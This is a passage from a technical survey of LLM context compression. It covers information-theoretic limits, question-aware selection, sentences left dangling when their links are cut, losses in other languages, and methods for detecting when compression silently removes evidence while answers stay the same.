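A model that always answered "no" would have an error of 0.5, so the summaries were no better than guessing. With 200 questions, even the worst result, 0.555, is within the range expected from random guessing. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, a retained fraction of roughly 0.002. In them, the model wrote that it could not store the set and instead described the kinds of things it contained, such as fake PayPal pages, files from a botnet, and sites about Montreal and hockey.

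A Bloom filter of the same size does better. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. A hash function, which converts any text into a position in the row, assigns each listed URL a position, and the software sets the bit there to 1. To check a URL later, the software computes its position again and accepts the URL if the bit is 1. The filter therefore accepts every listed URL, along with any unlisted URL that shares a position with a listed one. Storing 15,000 URLs in 14,300 bits sets about 65% of the bits to 1, so the filter wrongly accepts about 65% of unlisted URLs. Half the questions are about unlisted URLs, so the total error is about 0.325.

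Larger filters use several hash functions. With the ideal number of them, the error on these questions is

error = ½ × e^(−(ln 2)² × B/N),

where B is the number of bits and N the number of items. For the first sample, B/N is 14,300/15,000, or 0.953, and (ln 2)² is 0.480. Their product is 0.458, e^(−0.458) is 0.632, and half of that is 0.316. The actual filter does slightly worse because the ideal number of hash functions at this size is about two-thirds of one, and it has to use at least one.

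No method that always recognises listed URLs can get below ½ × 2^(−B/N), which is ½ × 0.516, or about 0.26. A method that may also reject some listed URLs can go a little lower. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the exact minimum for that case while studying what LLMs can memorise in training. If f is the share of listed items that the method rejects and p the share of unlisted items that it accepts, the space needed per item is at least

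(1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/p) + f log₂(f/(1 − p)) bits,

provided the listed items are a random and very small part of all possible items. At 0.953 bits per item, the lowest total error is about 0.22, reached by rejecting roughly 15% of listed URLs and accepting roughly 30% of unlisted ones.

The comparison slightly favours the filter, because Tirmazi and colleagues count eight bits for every character of the summary, while plain text can carry arbitrary data at only about six. A one-hash filter written as plain text would have an error of about 0.38, which is still clearly better than guessing. A filter's error also falls quickly as the filter grows. At 6.7 bits per URL, or about 100 kilobits in total, the error would be 0.02. Opus 4.8 had the same error with the full set in its context, and the filter would take up 1.4% of that space. It is an open question whether an LLM could reliably do the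 hashing and look-ups by reading such a filter in its context, but an agent could keep the filter outside the context and check it with a tool.

Tirmazi and colleagues describe their test as a snapshot of one endpoint, with one model, one prompt and one kind of question. They expect that other endpoints, later versions or different prompts might give different results, and they do not claim that compaction generally does much worse than a Bloom filter in real use. The 15,000 sampled URLs also contain little of the gist that a prose summary preserves well. But they have some structure that can be exploited, such as shared domains, which made the test easier than one with random strings.

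### How far compressors are from the best possible

In the generation game the player designs both the summary and its reader, but a developer who sends prompts to a commercial LLM cannot redesign the model. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, therefore treated the reader model as fixed and looked for the best compressor for it. They used rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The rate is the average fraction of the prompt that is kept. The distortion is the average penalty when the model's output, given the compressed prompt and the question, is scored against the correct answer.

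They defined two penalties for questions with one right answer. The 0/1 loss is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the error rate. The log loss is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The distortion-rate function gives the smallest distortion that any compressor can achieve at each rate.

To calculate the best trade-off between length and error, Nagle and colleagues run the reader model on every possible short version of every prompt and record the penalty for error. They then multiply the fraction of tokens each version keeps by a fixed weight, add the result to its penalty, and choose the version of each prompt with the lowest total. Suppose the full prompt has a penalty of 0.05, a version with half the tokens 0.10, and a version with a fifth of them 0.60. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are 0.25,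 0.20 and 0.64, so the half-length version is best. With a weight of 2, the totals are 2.05, 1.10 and 1.00, so the shortest version is best. Repeating the calculation with different weights traces out the trade-off.

The number of versions limits this method to tiny prompts. Deleting tokens from a 10-token prompt gives 1,024 possible versions, and a 100-token prompt has more than 10^30. Nagle and colleagues therefore used strings of four to ten zeros and ones, with seven questions such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. They also tried ten English prompts of at most 15 tokens.

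On the strings, Selective Context, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 were all far from the optimum. Only Adaptive QuerySelect beat the best possible compressor that does not see the question. It is the study's own variant of LLMLingua-2, and it reads the question and keeps more of some prompts than of others. On the English prompts, every method was well short of the optimum. The best short versions also gave much lower distortion than the full prompts. They kept about 30% of the prompt when the compressor knew the question and 60% when it did not.

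Real compressors probably could not close all of this gap, because the optimum is found by trying every version and checking the result against the correct answer, which a compressor in use doesn't have. A compressor that sees the question can also work out the answer itself and encode it in the compressed text. If the question is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and it does, the compressor can replace the string with a single "1" and the reader will still answer correctly.

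For longer texts, Nagle and colleagues had to estimate the best possible compression with a partial search that used 4,000 model calls per prompt. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the search did much better than existing methods when it used the question. Without the question, LLMLingua-2 and its variants often beat the search, so it had missed better compressions.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, replied that the algorithm is practical only for deletion and so does not cover summaries in general. On the binary strings, though, the optimum hardly changed when Nagle and colleagues allowed any shorter string instead of only deletions. This does not necessarily conflict with the tenfold advantage of generation over selection, which depends on a reader built to decode the summariser's code. A fixed LLM reading strings of ten symbols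 or fewer leaves little room for such a code.

Arda and Yener's own limit is on how short a summary can be for a chosen average distance from the text. For news articles, they estimate that distance by converting the summary and the article into numerical vectors that represent meaning. The limit therefore concerns overall similarity, and a returns policy without its sentence on sale items could still score as very similar to the original.

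### What knowing the question is worth

How much space you save by knowing the question depends heavily on what the other questions might be. For 1,000 independent on/off settings, knowing which one will be asked about reduces the budget from 1,000 bits to one. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) proposes a general figure for the extra bits needed when the question is unknown, covering prompts, KV caches and agent memory. The figure is H(Q), the entropy of the question, which is the number of bits needed to specify which question it is. For 1,000 equally likely questions that is about 10 bits, so an 11-bit summary should be enough. But with 11 bits for the 1,000 settings, the reader's average error cannot fall below about 0.44, hardly better than tossing a coin. H(Q) counts the bits needed to identify the question but not the bits needed to store answers to all the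 others.

They also give a lower limit on error for any short memory. The error is at least (H − B − 1) divided by log₂ of the number of possible answers, where B is the memory's size in bits and H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once the question is known. With 1,024 equally likely answers and 3 bits of memory, the limit is (10 − 3 − 1)/10, or 0.6. The limit holds for long summaries but is weak, because it is calculated as if the whole memory could be used for a single question. In the URL test, H was 1 bit and B was 14,300, so the limit is far below zero, while Guo and Li's formula puts the minimum error at about 0.22.

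Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove a stronger result for methods that delete or reweight cache entries. When attention can pick out individual tokens precisely, no method without information about future questions can guarantee a lower worst-case error than random sampling, beyond a constant factor. They construct texts with only twice as many entries as the budget allows, and every method that cannot see the questions makes a substantial error on some of them. A method that knows the pattern of future questions in advance can compress the same texts with no error.

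This result concerns guarantees, so a method could still beat random sampling on ordinary text. When Haverbeck and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on very long documents, any advantage was too small to detect. The model answered 37.0% of questions correctly with its full cache of 130,944 entries and 34.3% with a random 6,152 of them (about 5%). Three published methods scored between 32.4% and 35.2%, and the researchers' own best method scored 37.0%. Each score had a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 4.6 points, roughly as large as the widest gap between any two scores.

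Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, tested the same idea on text. They took 300 short passages with several questions each and gave the compressor only the first question. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged which sentences that question needed, and the researchers kept about a quarter of the text. Accuracy on the first question was 11.4 points higher than when sentences were deleted at random. On the later questions it was 0.4 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

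That average combines a gain of 4.3 points on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the known one and a loss of 2.9 points on the others. One passage describes the early career of the poet Pushkin, and the known question asked whether he was a published and recognised author. Selection kept the two sentences about his first poem and his reputation. A later question asked what happened to him in 1820, and the answer was that the government transferred him away from the capital. The model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.99 with the full passage to zero. Random deletion happened to keep the sentence about the transfer, and the model answered correctly.

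The same was true of summaries. Those written for the known question gave about the same accuracy on it as the full passage (88.5% or 89.2%, depending on which of two models wrote them). On later questions they did no better than random deletion, and one model's did slightly worse. When the same models wrote summaries for unknown questions, accuracy on later questions was 7.6 and 10.9 points above random deletion. LLMLingua-2, which does not use the question, was 12.5 points above. It mostly removes words such as "the" and "of", so it kept 48% of the content words in the sentences that later questions needed, compared with 26% for random deletion.

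The ranking of methods changed with the records of customer-service agents, whose later steps need exact order numbers and product codes. Keeping the parts needed for the next step beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later steps too, and LLMLingua-2 had no detectable advantage. This is probably because these records repeat the same few identifiers, so text kept for one step is also useful for the next. Yao and colleagues also tried spreading the budget across the steps the agent might take later. On a smaller sample, this improved results by 12.8 points on later steps but worsened them by 10.6 points on the next step.

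## Why can kept text become useless when other text is removed?

A compressor can keep the sentence that holds the answer and delete the sentence that connects it to the question. The reader model then has the answer in its context but cannot use it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, named this loss referential dangling and measured how often it happens. Related damage occurs inside sentences, when a compressor removes the word endings that show who did what, and across whole prompts, when it keeps the opening words but loses the task.

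### A missing link

One of Hu and colleagues' questions is which county Tim DuBois was born in. Three of the source's roughly forty paragraphs matter. The first introduces DuBois, who made his name in Nashville, the second gives his birthplace as Southwest City, Missouri, and the third places Southwest City in McDonald County. The compressor kept the first and third but deleted the birthplace. "McDonald County" was still in the prompt, but nothing connected it to DuBois, and the model answered "I don't know".

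*DeFT-RAG* (2026), which deals with searching document collections, uses the term "bridge entity" for something like Southwest City, which a reader needs to reach the answer but the question never names. Passages about bridge entities share few words with the question, so a ranking by similarity to the question puts them low. On MuSiQue, ordinary similarity search found every necessary passage for only 7% of three-step questions. Several question-aware compressors rank text by the same kind of score.

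A kept sentence can become useless when the noun its pronoun refers to is removed. *UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark for tools that prune and rank search results, includes a case about the weight of the Rosetta Stone. The pruner kept "It weighs approximately 760 kg" and dropped the sentence that names the stone. The model refused to answer, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.07.

Some failures are harder to notice than these refusals. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question asks how to promote "smart courts", and the source is a long Chinese report on technology in the judiciary. The compressor kept a sentence saying that courts become more efficient "through these integrated technologies" but deleted the section that lists them (AI, big data and cloud computing). The model replied "Improve informatization", which is on topic but omits what the user wanted to know.

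### Why scoring pieces one at a time cannot guarantee a usable result

Hu and colleagues define a selection method's output as dangling if it keeps a sentence relevant to the question without keeping at least one complete set of other sentences that would let a reader interpret and use it. Several sets may qualify. If DuBois's birthplace appears both in his biography and in a list of Missouri musicians, keeping either is enough. The definition counts only support that the source states outright, so a compressor may safely delete what a reader would know anyway.

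Most selection methods score each piece of text and keep the set with the highest total score that fits the budget. Suppose the invented shop's policy has three sentences of 10 tokens each, and the budget is 20 tokens. A customer asks for a refund on a jacket she bought on 3 March. The scores are also invented.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| We exchange sale items but do not refund them. | 0.9 |
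| Refunds go to the card used for the purchase. | 0.6 |
| Everything bought from 1 to 14 March is a sale item. | 0.4 |

The first two sentences total 1.5, the first and third 1.3, and the last two 1.0, so the compressor keeps the first two. The shortened input includes the rule that the shop does not refund sale items, but not whether the jacket is one. The first and third sentences would also have fit in the 20 tokens, and they would have shown whether the jacket can be refunded.

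Hu and colleagues' proof generalizes this example. Whenever the three pieces are the same length and the definition scores lowest, the method picks the pair without it, even though a complete pair was available. This can happen even if the scorer reads the whole document and the question, because the method adds up separate scores, and the sum can't reflect that the definition has almost no value unless the compressor also keeps the rule. The proof does not show that dangling is common. A scorer that ranked the definition second would choose correctly, and sometimes no complete selection fits the budget.

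It is also unclear how often definitions are removed because they score low. Hu and colleagues ranked all the sentences in 180 examples by similarity to the question, and the linking sentences averaged the 93rd percentile, above the answer sentences at the 84th. When ranked by self-information, the linking sentences averaged the 47th percentile and the answer sentences the 54th. The similarity-based compressor they tested selects text in 64-token chunks, so it can drop a high-scoring sentence because the rest of its chunk scores low, but they do not claim to know why any particular linking sentence was removed.

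Researchers in automatic summarisation faced this problem long before LLM prompts existed. Hu and colleagues credit Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein with a 2016 system that extracted a sentence only if it also extracted the text that the sentence's pronouns depend on. None of the six prompt compressors that Hu and colleagues tested has such a rule.

### How often it happens

The main tests used Beaver, a question-aware compressor that several of the same researchers built. It cuts a document into 64-token chunks, converts each chunk and the question to vectors, and keeps the chunks whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Hu and colleagues set it to keep 30% of the text and tested it on bridge questions, which require using one paragraph to find another. They counted a paragraph as surviving if at least half its content words remained, and a question as dangling if the answer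 paragraph survived but the paragraph leading to it did not.

Among bridge questions whose answer paragraph survived, 34.2% dangled on HotpotQA, 53.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 54.2% on MuSiQue, all of which are datasets of questions that need several facts. The rate depends heavily on how much text the compressor keeps. On a slightly broader HotpotQA sample, it was 6.3% when the compressor kept 70% of the text and 53.5% when it kept 20%.

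Hu and colleagues then ran six compressors on the same 184 HotpotQA questions, again at 0.30, this time checking sentences instead of paragraphs.

| Compressor | Basis for its scores | Uses the question? | Dangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Similarity to the question | yes | 32.1% |
| PartPrompt | Grammatical structure | no | 47.8% |
| Selective Context | Self-information | no | 51.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 | Trained classifier | no | 56.0% |
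| DAC | Attention | no | 58.7% |
| LongLLMLingua | Perplexity, given the question | yes | 59.8% |

The figure in the last row may be poor evidence of how LongLLMLingua performs as designed. Hu and colleagues describe their set-up as keeping the sentences with the lowest perplexity, but the published method chooses text differently.

The compressors mostly failed on different questions. Only 5.4% of the questions dangled under all six compressors, while 95% dangled under at least one. The overlap between any two compressors' failures was barely above chance (0.38 against an expected 0.34, where 1 means identical sets). A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by screening out a few hard questions.

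It is less certain how much of this is the DuBois kind of failure. Hu and colleagues inspected 40 flagged cases by hand and judged the missing paragraph necessary in 38. That paragraph contained the wording of the answer in 26 of the 38, and it defined an entity in only 10. In many flagged cases, the compressor may therefore have deleted the answer. That is also a serious loss, but a scorer can avoid it by recognising the answer, without tracking which passages depend on others.

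For long documents, the test was looser still and counted a sentence as dangling if it mentioned an entity whose first mention had been removed. All 80 documents had at least one such sentence, and on average 30.5% of the kept sentences were dangling. Academic papers had the highest rate, 36.5%, and legal texts were near the average. A reader can often follow a later mention of a well-known company or person without the first, so these figures are an upper estimate of the harm.

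### Swapping the missing paragraph back in

A compressor that keeps 30% of a text must drop something, so Hu and colleagues tested whether a better selection of the same length would have worked. For each dangling question, they restored the missing paragraph and removed low-scoring paragraphs that the datasets do not list as evidence until the text was no longer than before. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered from each version and, for comparison, from texts containing both supporting paragraphs.

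| Dangling questions | As compressed | After the swap | Both supporting paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (80) | 28.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (72) | 9.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% |
| MuSiQue (102) | 14.7% | 49.0% | 47.1% |

The swap gained 29 to 34 points without adding tokens, so Beaver had chosen poorly which text to keep for these questions. We can't infer how much a practical compressor could gain, because the swap relied on the datasets' own lists of which paragraphs matter. The swap also removed paragraphs known to be irrelevant, which may have helped in itself.

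Stronger models lose less accuracy when supporting text is removed. On the dangling MuSiQue questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 77.5% correctly from the compressed texts and 86.3% with both supporting paragraphs, a gap of 8.8 points, compared with 32 for Qwen3-8B. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, went from 69.5% to 93.7%. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% either way, because restoring the evidence corrected four answers and spoiled four others. That test covered all 184 bridge questions, dangling or not, which dilutes any effect. Still, four smaller models gained 8 to 9 points on a similar mixed sample of 200. GPT-5.5 probably filled in many of the missing links from its training, since both datasets draw on Wikipedia. It could not do that for text it had not seen in training, such as a shop's returns policy.

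### Restoring missing sentences automatically

Outside a benchmark, nobody has marked which paragraphs matter, so Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify deleted sentences that the kept text needs. For each name in the compressed text, their software looks up the deleted sentence that first mentioned it. The classifier takes a kept sentence, one of these deleted sentences and the question, and estimates whether the kept sentence needs the deleted one. The software then restores up to three of the highest-ranked deleted sentences. The researchers trained the classifier on 7,565 such pairs, built from HotpotQA's lists of evidence.

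The repair raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 300 HotpotQA questions from 56.7% to 61.3%. It corrected 23 wrong answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. It added about 40 tokens per question, which raised the retained fraction from 0.30 to 0.31.

Adding back the same number of deleted sentences, chosen at random, raised accuracy by 2.0 points. The classifier's advantage over random choice is about eight questions in 300, and a difference that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The experiment therefore does not show that the classifier finds the right sentences. Hu and colleagues tried adding back two, three, or all of the candidate sentences and used three because it gave the largest gain, which probably inflates the result a little.

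The gain also did not carry over reliably across models and compression methods. Mistral-7B gained 6.5 points, but Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 2.3, which was not significant. The repair added only 1.0 point each for the outputs of Selective Context and LLMLingua-2. The list of candidate sentences seems to be the weak part, because accuracy rose by 8.0 points when the researchers made sure it included the needed sentence.

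*TopoCompress* (2026) describes a way to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. The method links related passages in a graph and adds part of each high-scoring passage's score to its neighbours, so a bridge passage can rank well even if it hardly resembles the question. In one MuSiQue example, this raised a needed passage to seventh place, high enough to be kept. One example can't show how often the method works, but the graph does give the compressor some information about which passages belong together, which a sum of separate scores lacks.

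### Which details survive

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, measured how much of a model's output the original document still supports after the prompt is compressed. They compared LLMLingua, set to about 350 tokens, with xRAG, which replaces the whole context with a single vector. They used Mistral-7B as the reader throughout. To score this support, which they call grounding, they had Claude 3 Haiku split each response into claims and check each one against the source. The grounding score is the average over all claims.

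| Task | Task score: full text / LLMLingua / xRAG | Grounding: full text / LLMLingua / xRAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.66 / 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.45 / 0.52 |
| Summarising scientific papers | 0.83 / 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.62 / 0.39 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.49 / 0.45 |
| Trivia with a source document | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.72 / 0.73 |

On HotpotQA, Mistral-7B scored 0.28 with no context, so both compressed versions added almost nothing to its score. For summaries and conversations, the task score hardly changed because it was BERTScore, which rewards general similarity of meaning, but grounding fell sharply. A summary written from xRAG's vector resembled the paper's abstract almost as closely as one written from the full text, but more than half of the xRAG summary's claims had no support in the paper.

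LLMLingua scored much higher on HotpotQA, at 0.70, when Łajewska and colleagues gave it only the relevant paragraphs. Those paragraphs were already close to the target length, so LLMLingua kept about 91% of the text, compared with a quarter in the main test. Most of the improvement may come from this lighter compression, although the researchers took it as a sign that LLMLingua handles long, noisy contexts poorly.

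Their result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differs from LLMLingua's original result, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo lost almost no accuracy when the worked examples were compressed to a twentieth of their length. Mistral-7B solved 47.7% of the problems with full examples, 44.0% with no examples and 30.5% with examples compressed by LLMLingua, so it did worse with compressed examples than with none. Whether a compressed example is still usable evidently depends on the model.

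To test what xRAG's vector holds, Łajewska and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to write out the text behind it. For unfamiliar passages, the model recovered only 28% of the names, dates, numbers and other specific items. It recovered 39% of place names, 32% of organisations, 31% of people, 26% of plain numbers and 22% of dates. It also made up details in place of missing ones. When a passage stated that a singer married the composer Nikos Karvelas in May 1983, the model gave the year as 1985 and, depending on the prompt, called him a lyricist or a music producer. For a passage about Motel 6, it kept the company and its slogan but changed radio advertising that began in 1986 to advertising "since 1962". It rewrote an arithmetic problem about a band's earnings as "25 × 40 = 10".

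Łajewska and colleagues advise against judging a vector by one reconstruction, because different prompts drew out very different text. The vector may also hold some details that the model cannot write down. When they trained xRAG in two stages and gave each sentence its own vector, the share of specific items recovered rose from 13% to 50%. But accuracy on the full HotpotQA contexts was 14.5%, compared with 28.6% for the original single vector. The model could reproduce more facts but could not combine facts held in separate vectors.

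### Languages in which the small words matter more

Łajewska and colleagues tested only English, as most compression research does. Lukauskas (2026) compared ten languages in *Lost in Compression*, using the same 300 reading-comprehension questions in each. Developers have more reason to compress text in other languages, because the same passage takes 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as in English.

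The benefit of a passage can be measured by how many more questions a model answers correctly with it than without it, and the damage from compression by how much of that benefit is lost. GPT-5.4-mini answered 291 of the English questions correctly with the full passages and 211 without them, so the passages added 80 correct answers. After LLMLingua-2 cut the passages to about a third of their length, the model answered 257 correctly, which preserved 46 of the 80, or about 57%. In Lithuanian, the full passages added 82 correct answers and the compressed versions preserved only 8 of them, or about 10%.

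| Language | Target retained fraction 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Polish | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Hindi | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Lithuanian | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

A negative value means that the compressed passage was slightly worse than no passage at all. Newer or more multilingual readers did not close the gap. Across eleven models, Chinese lost the most, and at a retained fraction of 0.50 the largest Chinese losses were in models from Chinese companies. LLMLingua-2 was trained only on English transcripts. An early version of XProvence, which was trained on sixteen languages and also receives the question, showed no gap when GPT-5.4-mini was the reader. Lukauskas concludes that the training data caused the gap.

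At the lowest setting, the compressor kept 70% of the words containing numbers in Lithuanian and 61% in English, so it did not simply delete more facts in other languages. Lukauskas suspects that compression does more harm in Lithuanian because the language uses word endings, where English uses word order, to show who did something and to whom. He wrote 75 pairs of simple sentences and asked the model who performed the action. With the full text, the model was always right in both languages. After compression, it scored 98.7% in English and 82.7% in Lithuanian, and when it was wrong, it said that the text did not state the answer. The compressed text probably still contained the names, but without the endings that showed their roles. Lukauskas treats this test as preliminary. Chinese has no such endings, but most of its words consist of several characters, and deleting one character can leave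 a different word or no word at all.

Small words matter somewhat in English too. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, but removing "a" lowered scores. It also found that dropping a given word did more damage in long contexts.

A later version of XProvence, trained on translated text, failed more abruptly. At its stricter setting, it returned an empty context for 92% of the Chinese passages, with no warning. The software that divides text into sentences treated each Chinese passage as a single sentence, so XProvence could only keep all of it or none. GPT-5.4-mini still answered and got 64.3% right, about what it scores with no passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.7%, probably because it often declines to answer without the text, and Lukauskas counted refusals as errors.

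By contrast, compression did little harm to sorting legal documents by topic in the six languages he tested, and the title alone worked as well as the full document. Almost any fragment of a text shows its topic. The sample was small, with 24 documents per language.

### When the instruction is the part that goes

Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, studied the crudest form of selection, which keeps the first part of a prompt and drops the rest, on two sets of programming exercises. In MBPP, each prompt opens with a general request for Python code and then describes the exercise. Cut to its first 30%, it becomes "Write a Python function to solve", which doesn't identify the exercise. In HumanEval, the prompt begins with the name of the function and its inputs, so the kept text still gives some idea of the task.

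DeepSeek-Chat's success rate on MBPP fell from 56% to 2%, and its average reply grew from 18 tokens to 1,020, almost the maximum allowed. With no exercise to solve, it wrote template code and explanations. Compression saved about 21 input tokens per prompt but added about 1,000 output tokens, which cost more per token. On HumanEval, the success rate fell from 65% to 12%, and replies grew from 25 tokens to 131.

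Johnson explains the difference with a score for how much of the instruction survives. He assigns a weight to each part of the prompt and adds up the weights of the parts that are still complete, for a score of 0.15 on MBPP and 0.72 on HumanEval. The weights are his assumptions, and the HumanEval score does not follow from his formula. The function's opening line takes 12 tokens and the cut leaves 10, so no part is complete and the score should be zero.

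He also reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 75% of the MBPP exercises from the truncated prompts, down from 85%, which is hard to believe. A model can't solve an exercise without seeing its description unless it has memorised the exercises and guesses which one is meant. Either some descriptions reached the model or the scores are wrong, so the study is better evidence that this kind of loss can happen than of its size.

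## Why can an answer stay the same after its evidence is gone?

The simplest way to check a compressed prompt is to ask the model the same question with the original text and with the compressed text, then compare the answers. Different answers show that compression changed something, but matching answers are much weaker evidence that the needed information survived, because a model can reach an answer without the sentence that supports it. It may remember the fact from training, give a default answer, or guess from other cues in the remaining text.

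In Lei and Liu's example, a travel guide has lost its driving rule. One model still answers "the right" and passes this check, so the guide can still be sent to another model, which now answers "the left".

Silent evidence loss is formally defined for one question and one reader model. It occurs when compression removes any part of the evidence and the model's answer stays the same, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, whether or not that answer is correct. The remaining text may still be sufficient to answer the question, because "evidence" means the sentences that a dataset's annotators marked as support, and another sentence may contain the same fact.

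### Memory, defaults and shortcuts

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models answer correctly from a text that lacks the answer. It calls a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, sorted questions from three datasets by this definition. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly.

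The researchers then looked at why models can answer correctly without all the evidence. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and a fair chance when asked which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from the model's training. Joren and colleagues believe that facts learned in training explain most of the correct answers.

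Irrelevant or incomplete text can also make a model more likely to answer than it would be with no text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions when it had no context and 52% when it had search results. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without context and 18.6% with search results. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) also reports that models often use knowledge from their training to build plausible answers from inadequate text. A model may therefore answer confidently when its prompt has lost the evidence, even if it would have declined with no context.

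Whether a model can take a shortcut to an answer depends on what else is in the text. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA, a question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader is supposed to find out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote that book and then look up his best-known novel. But the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. A compressor could delete the paragraph connecting Vonnegut to that book without changing the answer.

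Sometimes either of two passages is enough to support an answer. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search had found both supporting passages, removing each passage separately and then both together. For seven questions (13.7%), the answer survived the removal of either passage but not of both. One of these questions asked for the name of a book series, and the relevant articles were about *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when it had either article, but a different one when it had neither. An agent that compacts its history repeatedly could lose one passage in the first round, pass an answer check, and give a wrong answer only after losing the other.

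### How often the answer survives

Lei and Liu made two shortened copies of each context. They deleted a supporting sentence from one and an equally long sentence not marked as support from the other. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, the model gave the same answer from both copies as it had from the full context.

That range overstates the harm because it includes answers that were wrong from the start and sentences whose content appeared elsewhere. The main test, which covered 4,459 pairs across four reader models, allows a narrower count. In 1,588 pairs, a simple text search found that the deleted sentence held the only mention of the answer or of an entity needed to reach it. The answer stayed the same in 751 of those (about 47%), though the search may have missed mentions under another name.

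Memory explains few of the 751 cases, since the models could answer only 87 of the questions correctly with no context. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of the 2024 study by Joren and colleagues, but Lei and Liu used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which have memorized far fewer facts than the large commercial models in that study. Small models probably rely more on defaults and guesses, which can be as stable as right answers even when they are wrong.

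MuSiQue allows a stricter test because its builders made some of its contexts unanswerable. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues picked one step at random and made sure that the answer to that step appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs. One of the researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 45. Lei and Liu's models gave the same answer from the unanswerable version for 18.3% to 22.4% of the questions they had answered correctly from the answerable one. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, this was 103 of 460 questions. Labelling errors may account for some of these repeated answers.

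Getting the same answer is also a poor sign that it is right. Lei and Liu built a third version of each MuSiQue context, the same length as the unanswerable one but with all the key paragraphs. When a model gave the same answer from all three versions, the answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time.

The evidence for the danger in the travel-guide example is weaker. Lei and Liu took texts with deletions that had left one model's answer unchanged and gave them to a model from another family. In 6 of 10 pairings, deleting the supporting sentence changed the second model's answer more often than deleting the other sentence. The second model's accuracy clearly fell in only one pairing.

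### Why the deletions must be equally long

Any deletion changes a model's output probabilities a little, and a long deletion usually changes them more than a short one. If a test compares intact texts with texts that have lost their evidence, a detector could therefore do well by measuring how much text is missing, without responding to the evidence.

Lei and Liu's benchmark, SEL-Pairs, prevents this by comparing two edited copies of the same context. One copy is missing evidence, and the control is missing the same number of tokens of other text, counted with the reader model's tokenizer. A detector passes if it gives a higher score to the copy without the evidence. A detector that responds only to length passes half the time, by chance. Comparing each copy's answer with the original also passes exactly half the time when both copies produce the original answer, because the two scores tie.

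For the main test, the researchers drew 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and usually took the control sentence from the same paragraph as the evidence. They fixed the inputs, the code and the main comparisons before running any model.

They compared their method with two common measures. Answer likelihood measures how far the probability of the original answer falls after the edit. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the model's probability distribution for the next token differs before and after the edit. It gives the most weight to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities may hardly change when the answer stays the same.

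### Deriving the SELD score

Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Lei and Liu's method, the Silent Evidence Loss Detector (SELD), compares all of these probabilities for the original text with those for the compressed text. It should respond when the model's preferences among possible answers change, but not when the model only becomes more or less confident overall.

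A model computes its probabilities from raw scores. It divides each score by a temperature, which sets how sharply it favours the top tokens, and then scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, this means

log-probability = score ÷ temperature − constant,

where the constant is the same for every token. The SELD calculation removes the constant and then the temperature:

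1. Take the logarithm of every probability, for the original text and for the compressed text.
2. Centre each list by subtracting its average from every entry. The constant disappears. Call the results **a** for the original and **b** for the compressed text.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between them, (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖**a**‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by the lengths cancels the temperature.
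4. Subtract the cosine from 1.

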